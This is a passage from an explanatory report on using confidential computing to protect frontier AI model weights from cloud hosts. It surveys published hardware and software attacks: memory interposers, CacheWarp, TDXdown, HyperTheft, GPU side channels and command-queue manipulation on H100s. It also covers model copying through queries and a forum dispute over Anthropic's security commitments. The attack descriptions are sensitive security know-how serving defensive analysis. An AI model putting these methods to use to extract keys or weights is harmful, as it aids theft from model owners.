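An owner can also refuse requests from any machine that isn't on a list. AMD already lets a registered cloud sign its attestation reports with a key tied to that cloud, and Intel's ownership endorsements serve a similar purpose. Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, is meant to work across Intel, AMD and Arm chips. The organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate containing the processor's unique identity number, and the verifier checks that number against the attestation evidence. In tests this added about five milliseconds. The organisation can also revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

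A key stolen from a machine that isn't on the list is rejected, because the chip maker's certificate ties each key to the processor it came from. The list helps the model owner by reducing the machines an attacker can use from every accepted server in the world to the few hundred that run the model.

But those servers are in the host's building, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. If the host signs the list, it vouches for itself. If the owner signs it after inspecting each server, the host regains custody as soon as the inspectors leave. The host may also have extracted the keys before the inspection. Sakurai suggests resetting the platform's secrets when a machine goes into service, which should make keys stolen earlier useless. Firmware updates can do the same by changing the attestation keys, but a determined host could repeat the attack.

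#### Memory with protection against replay

A processor could prevent these attacks by giving every block of memory a version number and using it in the encryption. The same data would then encrypt differently on each write, and the processor would reject an old block because its version was out of date. This defence would be part of the chip, so it wouldn't depend on who supplied the guards.

Version numbers are difficult to scale to large memories. If each 64-byte line of memory has an 8-byte version number, the numbers for 1 TB take up about 125 GB, far more than fits on the processor. They have to be stored in the same exposed memory modules, so the processor has to protect them too, usually with a tree of check values whose top stays on the chip. With eight branches at each level, the tree needs about 12 levels for 1 TB, compared with 8 for 512 MB. Checking a single read may then require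 several more reads, although the processor can cache frequently used parts of the tree.

Chuang and colleagues say that combining this protection with large memories needs more research, and expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. Even a fix would leave some information exposed, because memory addresses travel unencrypted, and the attack by Lee and colleagues used them. That leak would be a smaller worry for weights, because carefully written key-handling code reveals little through the addresses it uses.

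### GPU packages, HBM and NVLink

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a physical attack on an H100 or Blackwell package, on its HBM or on NVLink. The closest work measures the electromagnetic signals a GPU gives off as it calculates. Encrypting memory or links can't stop this kind of attack, because the GPU has to multiply by the unencrypted weights.

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, held a probe just above the bare chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer neural network. They needed 100,000 to 300,000 recordings on average, while an earlier attack had needed millions. They chose the inputs so that only one weight at a time affected the result they were measuring.

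In a second experiment, they tested an RTX 4090 desktop GPU running a language model with a billion parameters. An antenna up to a metre away, behind glass, still picked up leakage from the GPU, and the measurements showed statistical signs of the weights. Recovering the weights themselves would be much harder. By their estimate, an attacker may have to test up to 2⁴⁴ possibilities, about 18 trillion, for each weight. They suggest that this could be practical for the small add-on that a company has trained for an open-weight model. It is not feasible at present for a secret model with hundreds of billions of weights, and a server with eight GPUs working on large batches would produce a far noisier signal.

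The lack of published attacks on data-centre GPUs is only moderate evidence that they are safe, because the equipment is expensive, few academics can afford to destroy an H100, and the CPU is easier to attack. NVLink on Hopper servers looks like the weakest GPU target, since it carries plaintext over a circuit board. Researchers also once thought that tapping server memory was expensive, but the estimated cost fell from $170,000 to under $1,000 within about five years.

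## Flaws in firmware and software, and leaks through side channels

A host can attack a model without opening the server. It controls the hypervisor, decides when the confidential virtual machine (CVM) runs, carries all the CVM's traffic and installs the firmware. An intruder who takes over the hypervisor gets most of these powers and can use them remotely. A software attack can also run on every server at once, whereas someone has to fit an interposer to each machine.

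### Weaknesses in NVIDIA's design

Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, looked for such weaknesses while reconstructing the H100's design. They used definitions from NVIDIA's developer kit to decode 1,588 types of command, and wrote a program that caused memory errors to see how the GPU reported them.

They reported no way to bypass secure boot or attestation. The verifier uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so a compromised driver can't substitute a false one. They could not check the whole boot sequence because part of it is hidden inside the GPU.

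They found more problems in the traffic between the CVM and the GPU.

| Route | What the host can see or change | Possible effect | Gu and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Headers and queue pointers | Identify commands; repeat, reorder or skip them | Leak, and partial loss of integrity |
| Small memory transfers to that processor | Timing | Tell large transfers from small ones | Potential leak |
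| Memory error reports | One pointer | Count the errors | Low risk |
| Unified memory, which moves pages between CPU and GPU | The setup queue and its completion signals | Point the GPU at a different list of commands | Leak, and partial loss of integrity |
| Memory wiping | Wipe commands and completion signals | Watch the wiping; fake a completion signal | Needs stronger protection |
| CUDA, which carries the weights | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, because the software is closed |

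The command queue is the easiest to exploit. The driver stores a table of the queue's memory addresses in shared memory, and the first entry is the table's own address, so a host can find the table by checking the start of each 4,096-byte page for that page's own address. For a CVM with 64 GB of memory, like the ones in the study, that takes at most about 17 million checks. The table leads to the queue's read and write pointers, which the host can change. The host can't forge a command, because the GPU checks each encrypted message, but it may be able to make the GPU skip a command or run it twice.

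The other two integrity problems are also limited. A host that redirects the setup queue still can't run its own commands, because the GPU accepts only signed ones. A false "wipe complete" signal could lead the driver to reuse memory that still holds old data, but the host would not see that data because the memory stays behind the GPU's firewall.

None of these weaknesses gave the researchers any weights, but they could help a larger attack. The study covered drivers 550 and 570 on an H100, so later drivers and Blackwell GPUs may behave differently.

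Gu and colleagues disclosed their findings to NVIDIA's product security team but don't report a reply. They recommend encrypting the headers and pointers, and making commands take the same time whatever their size. NVIDIA has since given memory wiping its own pair of keys, one of which signs the wipe commands. The other was still unused, and the researchers guess that NVIDIA may eventually use it to encrypt the commands.

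### Attacks on the confidential virtual machine

A host that breaks into the CVM doesn't need to attack the GPU, and researchers have found several ways in from the hypervisor.

**CacheWarp** makes a program in the CVM continue with old data. A processor keeps recent changes in its cache and writes them to memory later. Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues (2024) showed in *CacheWarp* that a malicious hypervisor could pause an AMD CVM and discard those changes before the processor wrote them to memory. If a program has just changed a variable from "allowed" to "refused" and the hypervisor discards the change, the program reads "allowed" again. The researchers used the attack to log in over SSH without a password, gain full administrator rights and recover a private RSA key. An attacker with administrator rights inside a model owner's CVM could read the weights.

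AMD rated CacheWarp as medium severity and released a microcode patch in November 2023 for its third-generation EPYC processors. Microcode is low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. The first two generations got no patch because they lack SEV-SNP, and AMD found no problem in the fourth, which Gu and colleagues' H100 server used. A hostile host has no reason to install the patch, but the attestation report includes the microcode version, so the model owner can refuse to release the key to an unpatched machine.

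**Heckler** uses interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop its current work and run a handler. A hypervisor has to send some interrupts to a CVM for ordinary work. According to SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks*, researchers at ETH Zurich found that a malicious hypervisor could send others at chosen moments to change a program's data or the order in which it runs. The attack worked on both SEV-SNP and TDX, and could bypass a login or give the attacker administrator rights. SC Magazine's *Novel Ahoi attacks could compromise confidential VMs* reported that AMD blamed Linux's support for SEV-SNP rather than its own processors. The fix is therefore in the CVM's kernel, which the model owner can usually update without the host's help. Azure, which rents H100s with AMD processors, was not affected.

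**TDXdown**, a technique from a University of Lübeck team, lets a hypervisor run an Intel CVM one instruction at a time and observe the machine after each step. A second technique from the team counts instructions. Intel's *TDXDown* (2024) states that the attacker needs full control of the hypervisor and that the techniques make existing flaws in encryption software easier to exploit. Intel updated TDX to block the first technique, rated it low severity, and said it "represents very little risk in real world environments", according to Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek. Intel ruled the second out of scope.

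Stepping through a matrix multiplication would reveal little about the weights, because the program runs the same instructions whatever their values. But code that handles the weight key might take a different path for different keys, and stepping makes this flaw much easier to exploit. So the owner still needs well-written encryption software inside the CVM.

**The AMD microcode flaw (CVE-2024-56161)** is more serious. AMD processors are supposed to accept only microcode that AMD has signed, but the check was faulty, so a single rogue administrator with administrator rights on the host could load their own. Malicious microcode can change how the processor running the CVM behaves. AMD rated the flaw high severity (7.2 out of 10), with a high impact on both secrecy and integrity.

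The fix is a microcode update, plus new SEV firmware on some machines. Ubuntu tracks the faulty signature check under a second number, CVE-2024-36347, and advises that a full repair needs a BIOS update from the server's manufacturer. A customer can't install that update on a rented server. Before releasing the key, though, the owner can use the attestation report to confirm that the host has installed it, as with CacheWarp.

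### Later flaws in TDX and SEV-SNP

Intel addressed TDXdown in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module, its software for managing CVMs. That version stopped every single-stepping attack known at the time, but in 2025 *TDXploit*, by Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, presented new ones that worked against it. Gu and colleagues also cite TELESCOPE, a 2026 attack by some of the same researchers, which leaks data from a TDX machine through the performance counters of a neighbouring processor core.

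AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 also have a flaw, StackWarp (CVE-2025-29943), which researchers disclosed in January 2026. It lets the host shift the stack pointer of a program inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. The program uses that pointer to find its local data and the place to continue after finishing a function, so shifting it can make the program run the wrong code.

In a joint review with Microsoft, Intel described three flaws in the TDX module that broke the secrecy and integrity TDX is meant to provide. They let an attacker either forge a CVM's attestation data or take over the module completely. Forged attestation would let a host obtain the weight key much as TEE.fail does, but without an interposer. Google notes that its earlier review of version 1.0 with Intel also found several vulnerabilities.

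These reviews are partly good news, since the companies found the flaws by looking for them. But even a strict policy on firmware versions can't exclude a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

### What side channels reveal about weights

A side channel leaks information through the effects of a computation, such as how long it takes, how much power it uses or which parts of memory it accesses. Encryption doesn't remove these effects. A host can learn a lot from them, but recovering the weights of a large model is much harder than learning its size or activity.

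Transfer sizes and timing reveal the least. They show roughly how large the model is and how busy the GPU is, but not the value of any weight. Researchers have learned more from GPU caches, but according to Gu and colleagues, such attacks typically assume that the attacker and victim share the GPU. They therefore matter mainly if the attacker has already broken into the CVM.

Memory access patterns reveal more, but mostly about prompts. In a 2026 attack called TDXRay, researchers from UC San Diego, the German institute CISPA and Google reconstructed users' prompts word for word from a language model inside a TDX machine. They watched the memory accesses of the tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens. It looks up each piece of text in a table, so which parts of memory it touches depends on the text. Multiplying by a weight matrix reads the whole matrix in a fixed order, so the access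 pattern reveals little about the weights.

Activation functions can break that pattern. These are the non-linear steps between a network's matrices, and some software calculates them differently for different ranges of numbers. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) used this to recover first-layer weights and biases from a model in Intel SGX. In a simplified case, a neuron computes wx + b, and the attacker can see when the result crosses two known thresholds, t₁ and t₂. If the crossings happen at inputs x₁ and x₂, then

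w = (t₁ − t₂) / (x₁ − x₂)

and b follows from either crossing. The researchers report that their attack beats earlier ones that copied a network through its answers and needed around 100 queries per weight, as *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes. But the attacker has to choose the inputs to the layer, which is possible only for the first one. The calculations also have to run on the CPU, whereas a hosted frontier model does them on the GPU.

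#### Power measurements

Power analysis is an old way to steal encryption keys. The attacker records a chip's power use while the chip processes many known inputs. For each possible value of a small part of the secret, they calculate how many bits would change inside the chip, then keep the value whose predicted changes best match the recordings. Researchers have used the same method on neural networks, but only to recover a few weights.

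*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a side-channel attack could recover a whole network. It simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements, which no real attacker has. The table gives the number of recordings the attacker needed to make a copy about as accurate as the original, with the AES cipher for comparison.

| Target | Layers | Recordings needed |
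|---|---|---|
| AES key | 1 | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11, an image network | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, an image network | 21 | More than 200,000 |

The number grows exponentially with the number of layers but depends little on the number of weights. Recovering exact weights is harder still and can take more than 150,000 recordings even for a simple network. Adding a little noise multiplied the number of recordings needed by about a hundred. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million.

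Rounding can hide differences between weights from an attacker who measures a chip's side channels. Chips often add up many products in 16-bit numbers. Between 8 and 16, the available values are about 0.0078 apart, so if the running total is 8, adding anything smaller than about 0.0039 leaves it unchanged. With an input of 1, weights of 0.001 and 0.003 then produce the same total, and the attacker can't distinguish them by measuring it. A network also discards information as it works, so the data vary less in its deeper layers and give the attacker less to compare.

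This is good evidence that power analysis can't steal a frontier model today. Frontier models are far larger than ResNet-18 and run on GPUs that process many requests at once. A host can read a server's total power draw without opening the server, but those readings average over far more than one multiplication. But Qaiss and colleagues don't rule out better methods, and they found approximate copies much easier to get than exact ones.

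### HyperTheft and the patterns in encrypted memory

*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attacks neural networks protected by AMD SEV. Like TEE.fail, it relies on repeated ciphertexts, which let the host see when a network writes the same value to an address twice in a row. The attack produces a different set of weights that does roughly the same job as the original, although some security writers describe it as extracting the model's weights.

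The network's intermediate results often contain identical values because ReLU, a common activation function, turns every negative number into zero. Repeats would be rare if the results were arbitrary decimals. Which values repeat depends on the input and the weights.

1. The attackers train their own small networks on tasks similar to the victim's, such as telling two kinds of photograph apart.
2. They run these networks and record a 1 whenever a memory location receives the same value twice in a row, and a 0 otherwise.
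3. They train another network, the hyper-network, to take such a record and output weights for a stand-in model that does the same task.
4. They record the victim while it processes one input, and feed that record to the hyper-network.

Training the hyper-network took about seven and a half hours on one consumer GPU. The attackers need to know what kind of input the victim model accepts, but they don't need to know the model's structure or query it.

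For victims with two categories, the stand-ins were right 77% to 97% of the time, depending on the task. Victims with ten categories required at least ten recordings, one per category. For a ResNet image network that was 90% to 95% accurate, a five-layer stand-in reached 68% to 73% accuracy. Letting 21 stand-ins vote raised this to between 91% and 94%.

The test conditions were very different from those of a hosted language model. The victims were small image classifiers and a stock-price predictor. In the largest, a vision transformer, only the attention layers were inside the protected area, and the attackers already had the rest. The researchers simulated many of the recordings because the tool for collecting them didn't work with current SEV-SNP firmware. Since the method handles each category separately, a language model with 100,000 possible tokens would need 100,000 stand-ins, and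 nobody has shown that this works.

More importantly, HyperTheft depends on a network writing its intermediate results to the CPU's main memory. When a model runs on an H100 or B200, those results stay in the GPU's memory, where the firewall stops the host from reading them. Intel TDX also returns zeros when host software tries to read a CVM's encrypted memory. The method could matter for models that run on CPUs, and Yuan and colleagues suggest a low-overhead defence, which adds a tiny random number to each result before writing it to memory so that equal values no longer look equal.

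According to both papers, a thief doesn't need the original weights if a substitute works well enough. For large models, though, the known ways of making a substitute through a side channel either fail or haven't been tested.

### Flaws in the model owner's own software

Isolation keeps other software out of the protected area, but it doesn't make the software inside safe. An inference server reads prompts from strangers, and a bug in how it handles them could let an attacker run their own code in the CVM. Attestation would still pass, because the server is the program the owner approved, and a bug that appears only while it is running doesn't change the measurements taken at startup.

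The attacker then has to get the weights out of the CVM. Because a CVM normally reaches the network through the host, an attacker working with the host could send the weights out at full network speed. If the owner allows only model answers to leave, a server that produces 5,700 tokens a second, with about two bytes of information in each, can leak roughly 11 KB per second. At that rate, extracting a 397 GB model would take more than a year.

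The 32-byte weight key, however, would fit into about 16 tokens, and the host already has the encrypted file, so limits on outgoing data protect the weights only if the program erases the key after loading them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's requirement that protected code be small and audited is also hard to apply to a modern inference engine, which is large and changes often.

An attacker can also try to get malicious code approved. For example, the host, or someone working for it, could slip a back door into an open-source library that the inference engine uses. If the owner updates the engine and testing misses the back door, the owner signs the new version and adds its hash to the release policy. The key service then releases the key to the compromised program, because attestation proves which program is running but doesn't check it for malicious code.

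Unmodified inference engines can lose a large share of their throughput in confidential mode, so weight owners have good reason to install patches from NVIDIA and smaller vendors. Each patch runs where the weights are decrypted and so could expose them. Owners can review updates before installing them, but this also delays security fixes.

### Copying a model through its answers

Anyone who can use a model can try to imitate it without breaking any protection, by sending it many questions and training a "student" model on the answers. For an image classifier, the confidence score for each category is the most useful output for copying, so hiding the scores makes copying harder. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, to match the victim model's accuracy, a student that saw only the final label needed at least 80% as many queries as the victim had training examples. Starting the student from HyperTheft's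 stand-in weights cut this to about 15%.

The owner of a language model can't hide its answers in the same way, because the text is the product. A student model can also learn much more from a long answer than from a single label. The host may not even have to query the model itself. It can collect every conversation as training data if users' encrypted connections end at the host's front-end server. Keeping prompts private from the host would therefore also protect the model, even if its owner cares only about the weights.

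Imitation doesn't recover the original weights, and the student model usually does worse than the original where the thief had few examples. Mathematical methods can extract exact weights from answers alone, but Qaiss and colleagues point out that these methods work on relatively small, simple networks and typically need 64-bit arithmetic, while large models use 16 bits or fewer. The defences against copying are query limits, monitoring and contract terms, none of which confidential computing provides.

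### The need to trust NVIDIA

A model owner that removes the host from the trusted computing base still has to trust NVIDIA. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, write that trusted execution environments are faster and easier to deploy than purely cryptographic methods, but that their security depends on the manufacturer and is difficult to prove rigorously.

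NVIDIA's signing keys matter most. Someone who could issue false certificates for GPUs would not need to break the CPU:

1. The host attaches a fake GPU to a genuine CVM. The fake could be a simple device, or software that imitates one.
2. The fake signs a report with the expected firmware measurements, and its certificate leads back to NVIDIA.
3. The CVM accepts the device and agrees on session keys with it.
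4. The CVM decrypts the weights, encrypts them with those session keys and sends them to the fake GPU, which belongs to the host.

It would not help to check that the GPU that signed the report is also the one at the other end of the session, because here the same fake GPU does both. An attacker could also use an identity key stolen from one real GPU, until NVIDIA found out and revoked it. Nobody has published such a theft from an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. But in March 2026 the researcher Mark Ermolov announced the extraction of a root key from the fuses of Intel's Gemini Lake, a low-power consumer chip, and no update can replace a key in fuses.

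NVIDIA, or a thief with its firmware signing key, could sign a version that opens the GPU's firewall to the host. The altered firmware would have a new hash, but NVIDIA also signs the list of hashes that verifiers accept, so it could add the new one. A model owner can protect itself by keeping its own list of approved versions, which would exclude a build made for one target. That list doesn't protect against a back door in a version the owner has already approved, and most of the firmware is closed source, so the owner can't inspect it for one.

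NVIDIA has little reason to steal from its customers, and one proven case would badly damage its business. The more realistic dangers are a stolen key, a government order or a mistake in code that few outsiders can read. AMD and Intel present the same risks, and AMD's microcode flaw shows that a signature check can fail even when nobody has stolen the key.

More openness from NVIDIA would help with mistakes in the firmware and software. Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain the purpose of the registers that a host can still read, and why one of the GPU's security processors can decrypt data but not encrypt it, which leaves its completion signals exposed. Model owners can't answer those questions from an attestation report, which identifies the firmware but doesn't describe what it does.

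## Which model developers use it, and for what

No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it uses confidential computing to hide its weights from Amazon, Google or Microsoft in their ordinary cloud regions. The confidential computing systems already in use in the cloud protect prompts, and the public promises to protect weights apply to servers on customers' own premises.

| Developer | Where the model runs | Stage | Stated aim |
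|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | A dedicated cloud service, Model Vault | In production since September 2026 | Hide prompts from the host and from Cohere |
| Apple | Private Cloud Compute, partly on Google's servers | In use | Hide users' requests from Google and from Apple |
| Google | Gemini on customers' Dell servers | Preview in May 2026 | Protect the model and the customer's data |
| SpaceXAI | Customers' Dell servers | Announced plan | Protect the weights and the customer's data |
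| Anthropic | Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds | Published research; no statement of use | Hide weights, prompts or both |
| OpenAI | Several clouds, including Microsoft's | Called for the technology in 2024; no statement of use | Hide weights and, later, prompts |

### Cohere's encrypted Model Vault

Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells language models to businesses, runs each Model Vault for a single customer. It launched an encrypted version on 16 September 2026. Customers pay nothing extra for it, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), so Cohere absorbs the cost of any lost speed.

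Before sending anything, the customer's software checks an attestation result from Intel's service. It encrypts each prompt with a public key that the TEE generated, so the load balancer and the network carry only ciphertext. The prompt becomes readable inside a CVM, which uses Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP with an NVIDIA GPU in CC mode. Each answer also comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether the system runs a new check for every request or only when it starts.

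In *Security Model*, Cohere aims to prevent both the cloud provider and itself from reading prompts or responses. It doesn't promise to hide the weights from the cloud provider, but they get some protection because they are in the same TEE as the prompts, which the hypervisor can't read. The host might still get the weights if it could obtain the key to the stored weight file, and Cohere doesn't say who holds that key.

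Cohere says the remaining risks include side channels, attacks that need deep physical access (such as power analysis and probing inside a chip), and the host's ability to see when requests arrive and how large they are. The memory interposer in TEE.fail is much simpler than either of those physical attacks, and it would let a host forge the CPU evidence that customers check. The host could then pose as a genuine vault and read the prompts customers send it.

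When NVIDIA announced Confidential Bare Metal in October 2026, it said Cohere planned to use the mode in a product. That would require changes to the present design, in which the confidential virtual machine is the protected boundary. Bare metal suits a developer that wants to block access by the host, but Cohere's customers also want to block access by Cohere. They would need proof that the operating system Cohere installs on the machine could not read their prompts.

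### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple built Private Cloud Compute on servers with its own chips and now runs part of it on Google's servers, with Intel TDX and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Its published aim, like Cohere's, is to protect users' requests. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google's Private AI Compute have the same aim.

Some of Apple's defences protect prompts but would do little to protect weights. Apple designed the system so that an attacker who has compromised one server can't steer a chosen person's requests to it, and sees only the requests that happen to arrive there. But every server running a given model holds the same weights, so an attacker who wanted the model would need to compromise only one server.

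Apple also takes X-ray and optical images of the circuit boards in its own servers during manufacture, and later images a sample of them again to look for changes. This could reveal an interposer or a modified board. It is unclear whether Apple does the same for the servers Google supplies.

Apple probably has less reason than most developers to hide its model weights from Google, its host. Under a deal the two companies announced in January 2026, Apple bases its newer models on Google's Gemini, so Google already has much of what it could learn by copying them.

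### Gemini and SpaceXAI on customers' premises

When a developer installs its model in a customer's data centre, the customer becomes the host. NVIDIA described two such arrangements during a Dell conference in May 2026. Google was offering Gemini 3.0 in preview on Dell servers with Blackwell GPUs through Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's cloud software at a customer's site. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, planned to bring its latest models to Dell's servers too.

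NVIDIA is more explicit about SpaceXAI, promising to keep "model weights and enterprise data protected end to end". For Gemini, it refers to a private confidential environment, and says more generally that the technology lets companies deploy frontier models without exposing the developer's intellectual property. Both statements come from NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs. One describes a preview and the other a plan, so they don't show that a developer has already entrusted protected weights to many customers.

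NVIDIA's grouping of the models is some evidence that protecting weights was the main purpose. It listed the proprietary models under confidential computing and the open-weight models, including DeepSeek's and its own Nemotron, separately as running on the same range of servers. Protecting customers' prompts wouldn't explain this split, because a bank's prompts are just as sensitive whichever model it uses. The obvious difference is that open-weight developers don't need to keep their weights secret.

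Google runs Gemini in its own cloud regions, so it has no outside host to hide the model from there. It needs that protection only when Gemini runs in a customer's building, where the customer has indefinite physical access to the server. If the server has one of the AMD or Intel processors that TEE.fail broke, the customer could install an interposer without having to get past another company's security.

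Most customers lack a hyperscaler's engineers and would have trouble carrying out the attack. But a customer with a stolen model could keep using it after the licence ended, on servers it already owned, and the developer might never find out. The developer also has to guard against every customer, since one successful theft is enough. Who holds the weight key matters even more here, because a customer that ran the key store could take the key.

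### OpenAI's call for protected accelerators

In May 2024 OpenAI published *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, which called on the industry to extend confidential computing from CPUs to AI accelerators. OpenAI proposed giving each GPU a cryptographic identity, so that a developer could encrypt weights for particular GPUs and no other machine could decrypt them. The H100 already supported attestation, but NVIDIA's GPUs still receive weights that the CPU has decrypted and re-encrypted. OpenAI's proposal is therefore closer to the accelerator-only design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic described a year later.

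OpenAI does not appear to have said since then that it serves any model in confidential mode. NVIDIA did not support that mode on the Grace Blackwell racks at Google Cloud that serve ChatGPT until October 2026. OpenAI may have used it on other servers, or on those racks after that date.

OpenAI's later public plans concern prompts. In November 2025, while contesting a demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations in its lawsuit with the *New York Times*, OpenAI wrote that its long-term plans included encryption on the user's device, which would keep conversations private even from OpenAI. It also planned automated checks that could pass serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of human reviewers. Such a system would probably need to process the encrypted messages in TEEs, which would then also hold the weights, but OpenAI presented it as a privacy measure.

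### Anthropic's research and its published controls

Anthropic has published more about confidential inference than any other frontier developer, but has not said that it uses the technique for Claude. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, as available directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. It also listed versions for the US government on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds.

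In early 2026 Anthropic considered going further than its general design with Pattern Labs. In February it listed seven candidate security projects, according to its *Previous goals* (2026), including a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's research and development. By April it had chosen two others, a small trial of working under extreme security and a method for proving which weights produced an answer. That method could reveal that someone had altered a model but would not stop anyone from copying it.

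The February report also describes some of the controls that protect the weights. A second employee has to approve access to the weights, staff log in with hardware security keys, and privileged accounts have to log in again every hour. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the next report, which covers February to July 2026, lists ten controls, including limits on how much data can leave the network. Confidential computing is not one of the ten. Anthropic withheld caveats on six of them, so the public list is incomplete.

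Those controls work mainly against someone who attacks through Anthropic's staff, accounts or network, such as a thief with an employee's password. A cloud provider that copied the virtual machine's memory from outside it would avoid most of them, because it would never have to log in to Anthropic's systems.

Anthropic's most recent goals suggest that it wants more control over the building and the machine. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap of October 2026, Anthropic (2026) added goals for physical security in data centres and for platform security, which it says matter more as it builds its own data centres and deploys on bare metal. It also plans to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". In May it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. In a trial, it has since tested how such networks affect productivity, but not the physical security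 that would go with them.

Anthropic would be the host in its own data centre, and an attacker would have to get past its guards to install an interposer. This would protect against physical attacks more completely than any current CPU does, but it would not protect the copies of Claude in other companies' data centres.

### TPUs and Trainium

Anthropic runs Claude on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as on NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA's CC mode covers only NVIDIA's hardware, so Anthropic could not use it to protect every copy of Claude.

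Google has confidential computing for its own chips, TPUs. Private AI Compute, which it announced in November 2025, processes users' data on TPUs in a protected environment, and the newer TPU 8tx is a confidential version of the chip. Google has published few details about how the protection extends from the CPU to the TPU. By the end of 2025, it had released a summary of an outside audit of Private AI Compute but no source code.

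Google's own users have to decide whether to trust its promise about their data. A developer such as Anthropic would be relying on Google to protect its model weights from Google itself, since Google designs the TPU, owns the building and vouches for the chip.

Trainium appears to have no publicly described equivalent to CC mode. Amazon relies instead on its Nitro system, which can stop a rogue administrator and perhaps an intruder, but Amazon designs and attests Nitro itself.

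A developer that wanted to hide one model from all of its hosts would therefore have to build and audit a separate system for each kind of chip. Protecting only the NVIDIA servers would still be worthwhile against a host that runs the model only on those servers, but not against Google or Amazon if the same weights were also on those companies' own chips.

### The dispute over Anthropic's compute providers

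In November 2025, Anthropic's reliance on other companies' data centres led to a public argument on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that Amazon, Google or Microsoft could take Claude's weights, and that Anthropic had promised to prevent this under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks.

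Habryka's argument had five premises:

1. The version then in force, 2.2, committed Anthropic to protect its stronger models against several kinds of attacker, including "corporate espionage teams". This set of protections was called the ASL-3 Security Standard.
2. Staff and executives at the cloud companies were not "insiders", a group that the standard partly excluded. Nor were the companies among the roughly ten exceptionally capable non-state groups that it also excluded.
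3. Anthropic sent the weights to many ordinary data centres belonging to these companies.
4. If a senior executive approved the theft, the company's own team would have almost unlimited physical access. It could alter the access logs or send a new copy of the model to a machine it had prepared.
5. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.

Habryka complained that Anthropic's policy promised more than the company did, but didn't call its choice especially reckless. Habryka also suspected, with less confidence, that Microsoft's data centres were weak enough for outside attackers to succeed too.

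Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. In a later email, he pointed to a May 2025 change that excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said a theft by a provider's executives was outside the policy's scope for the same reason. He also doubted that cloud providers had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft while AI was anywhere near its current abilities.

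These replies don't amount to a claim that the hosts can't take the weights. If ASL-3 was never meant to cover a provider's executives, applying it everywhere would not stop them from taking the weights.

#### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as one who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". A cloud provider's staff have access to such systems, and Karnofsky cited a US government definition of insider risk that seemed to support including them. Habryka answered that this would count about 2,000 to 3,000 people as insiders, when readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that few people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, but the definition depends on access to the machines.

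Anthropic's explanation of the May 2025 change favours Habryka's reading. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic justifies the exclusion by referring to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" and doesn't mention cloud providers. Anthropic repeats the definition in its February 2026 risk report without saying whose staff it includes.

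#### Whether the weights run in a locked-down environment

In an earlier thread on the same question, another participant objected that nobody had shown that the existing protections were inadequate. This person understood that the weights ran inside a locked-down TEE and that a hardware security module supplied keys only when needed. They added that the building had its own defences against insiders and that the same cloud companies ran top-secret systems for the US government.

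Reportedly, Claude runs in ordinary data centres as well as government ones, and someone with full physical access could read its weights from memory. Anthropic's white paper calls for changes at cloud providers, which suggests that the providers had not made all of them.

Neither side had direct evidence of how the servers were set up, and the participant who described the TEE gave no source. The TEE could not have been a standard product on NVIDIA GPUs, because Azure and Google Cloud sold confidential machines with only one GPU each, too few for a frontier model. Anthropic might have negotiated a custom arrangement, as Apple did with Google. But its weights were also on TPUs and Trainium, so one such arrangement would not have protected them everywhere.

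Habryka's side inferred the physical weakness from general knowledge of computer security and did not describe an attack on a server running Claude. The inference is still strong, because TEE.fail had shown a month earlier that an interposer could extract keys from both Intel and AMD CVMs. Even if the weights were in a typical TEE, a host willing to attack its own hardware might get the key. The description of a locked-down environment addresses the threat from a rogue administrator better than the threat from the executive in Habryka's fourth premise.

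Whether a host would try to steal the weights is harder to settle. Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. If that 6% held for five years, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 27%. Karnofsky thought a company was unlikely to decide to try, and Habryka agreed that discovery would cause a scandal comparable to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

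#### The policy that applies now

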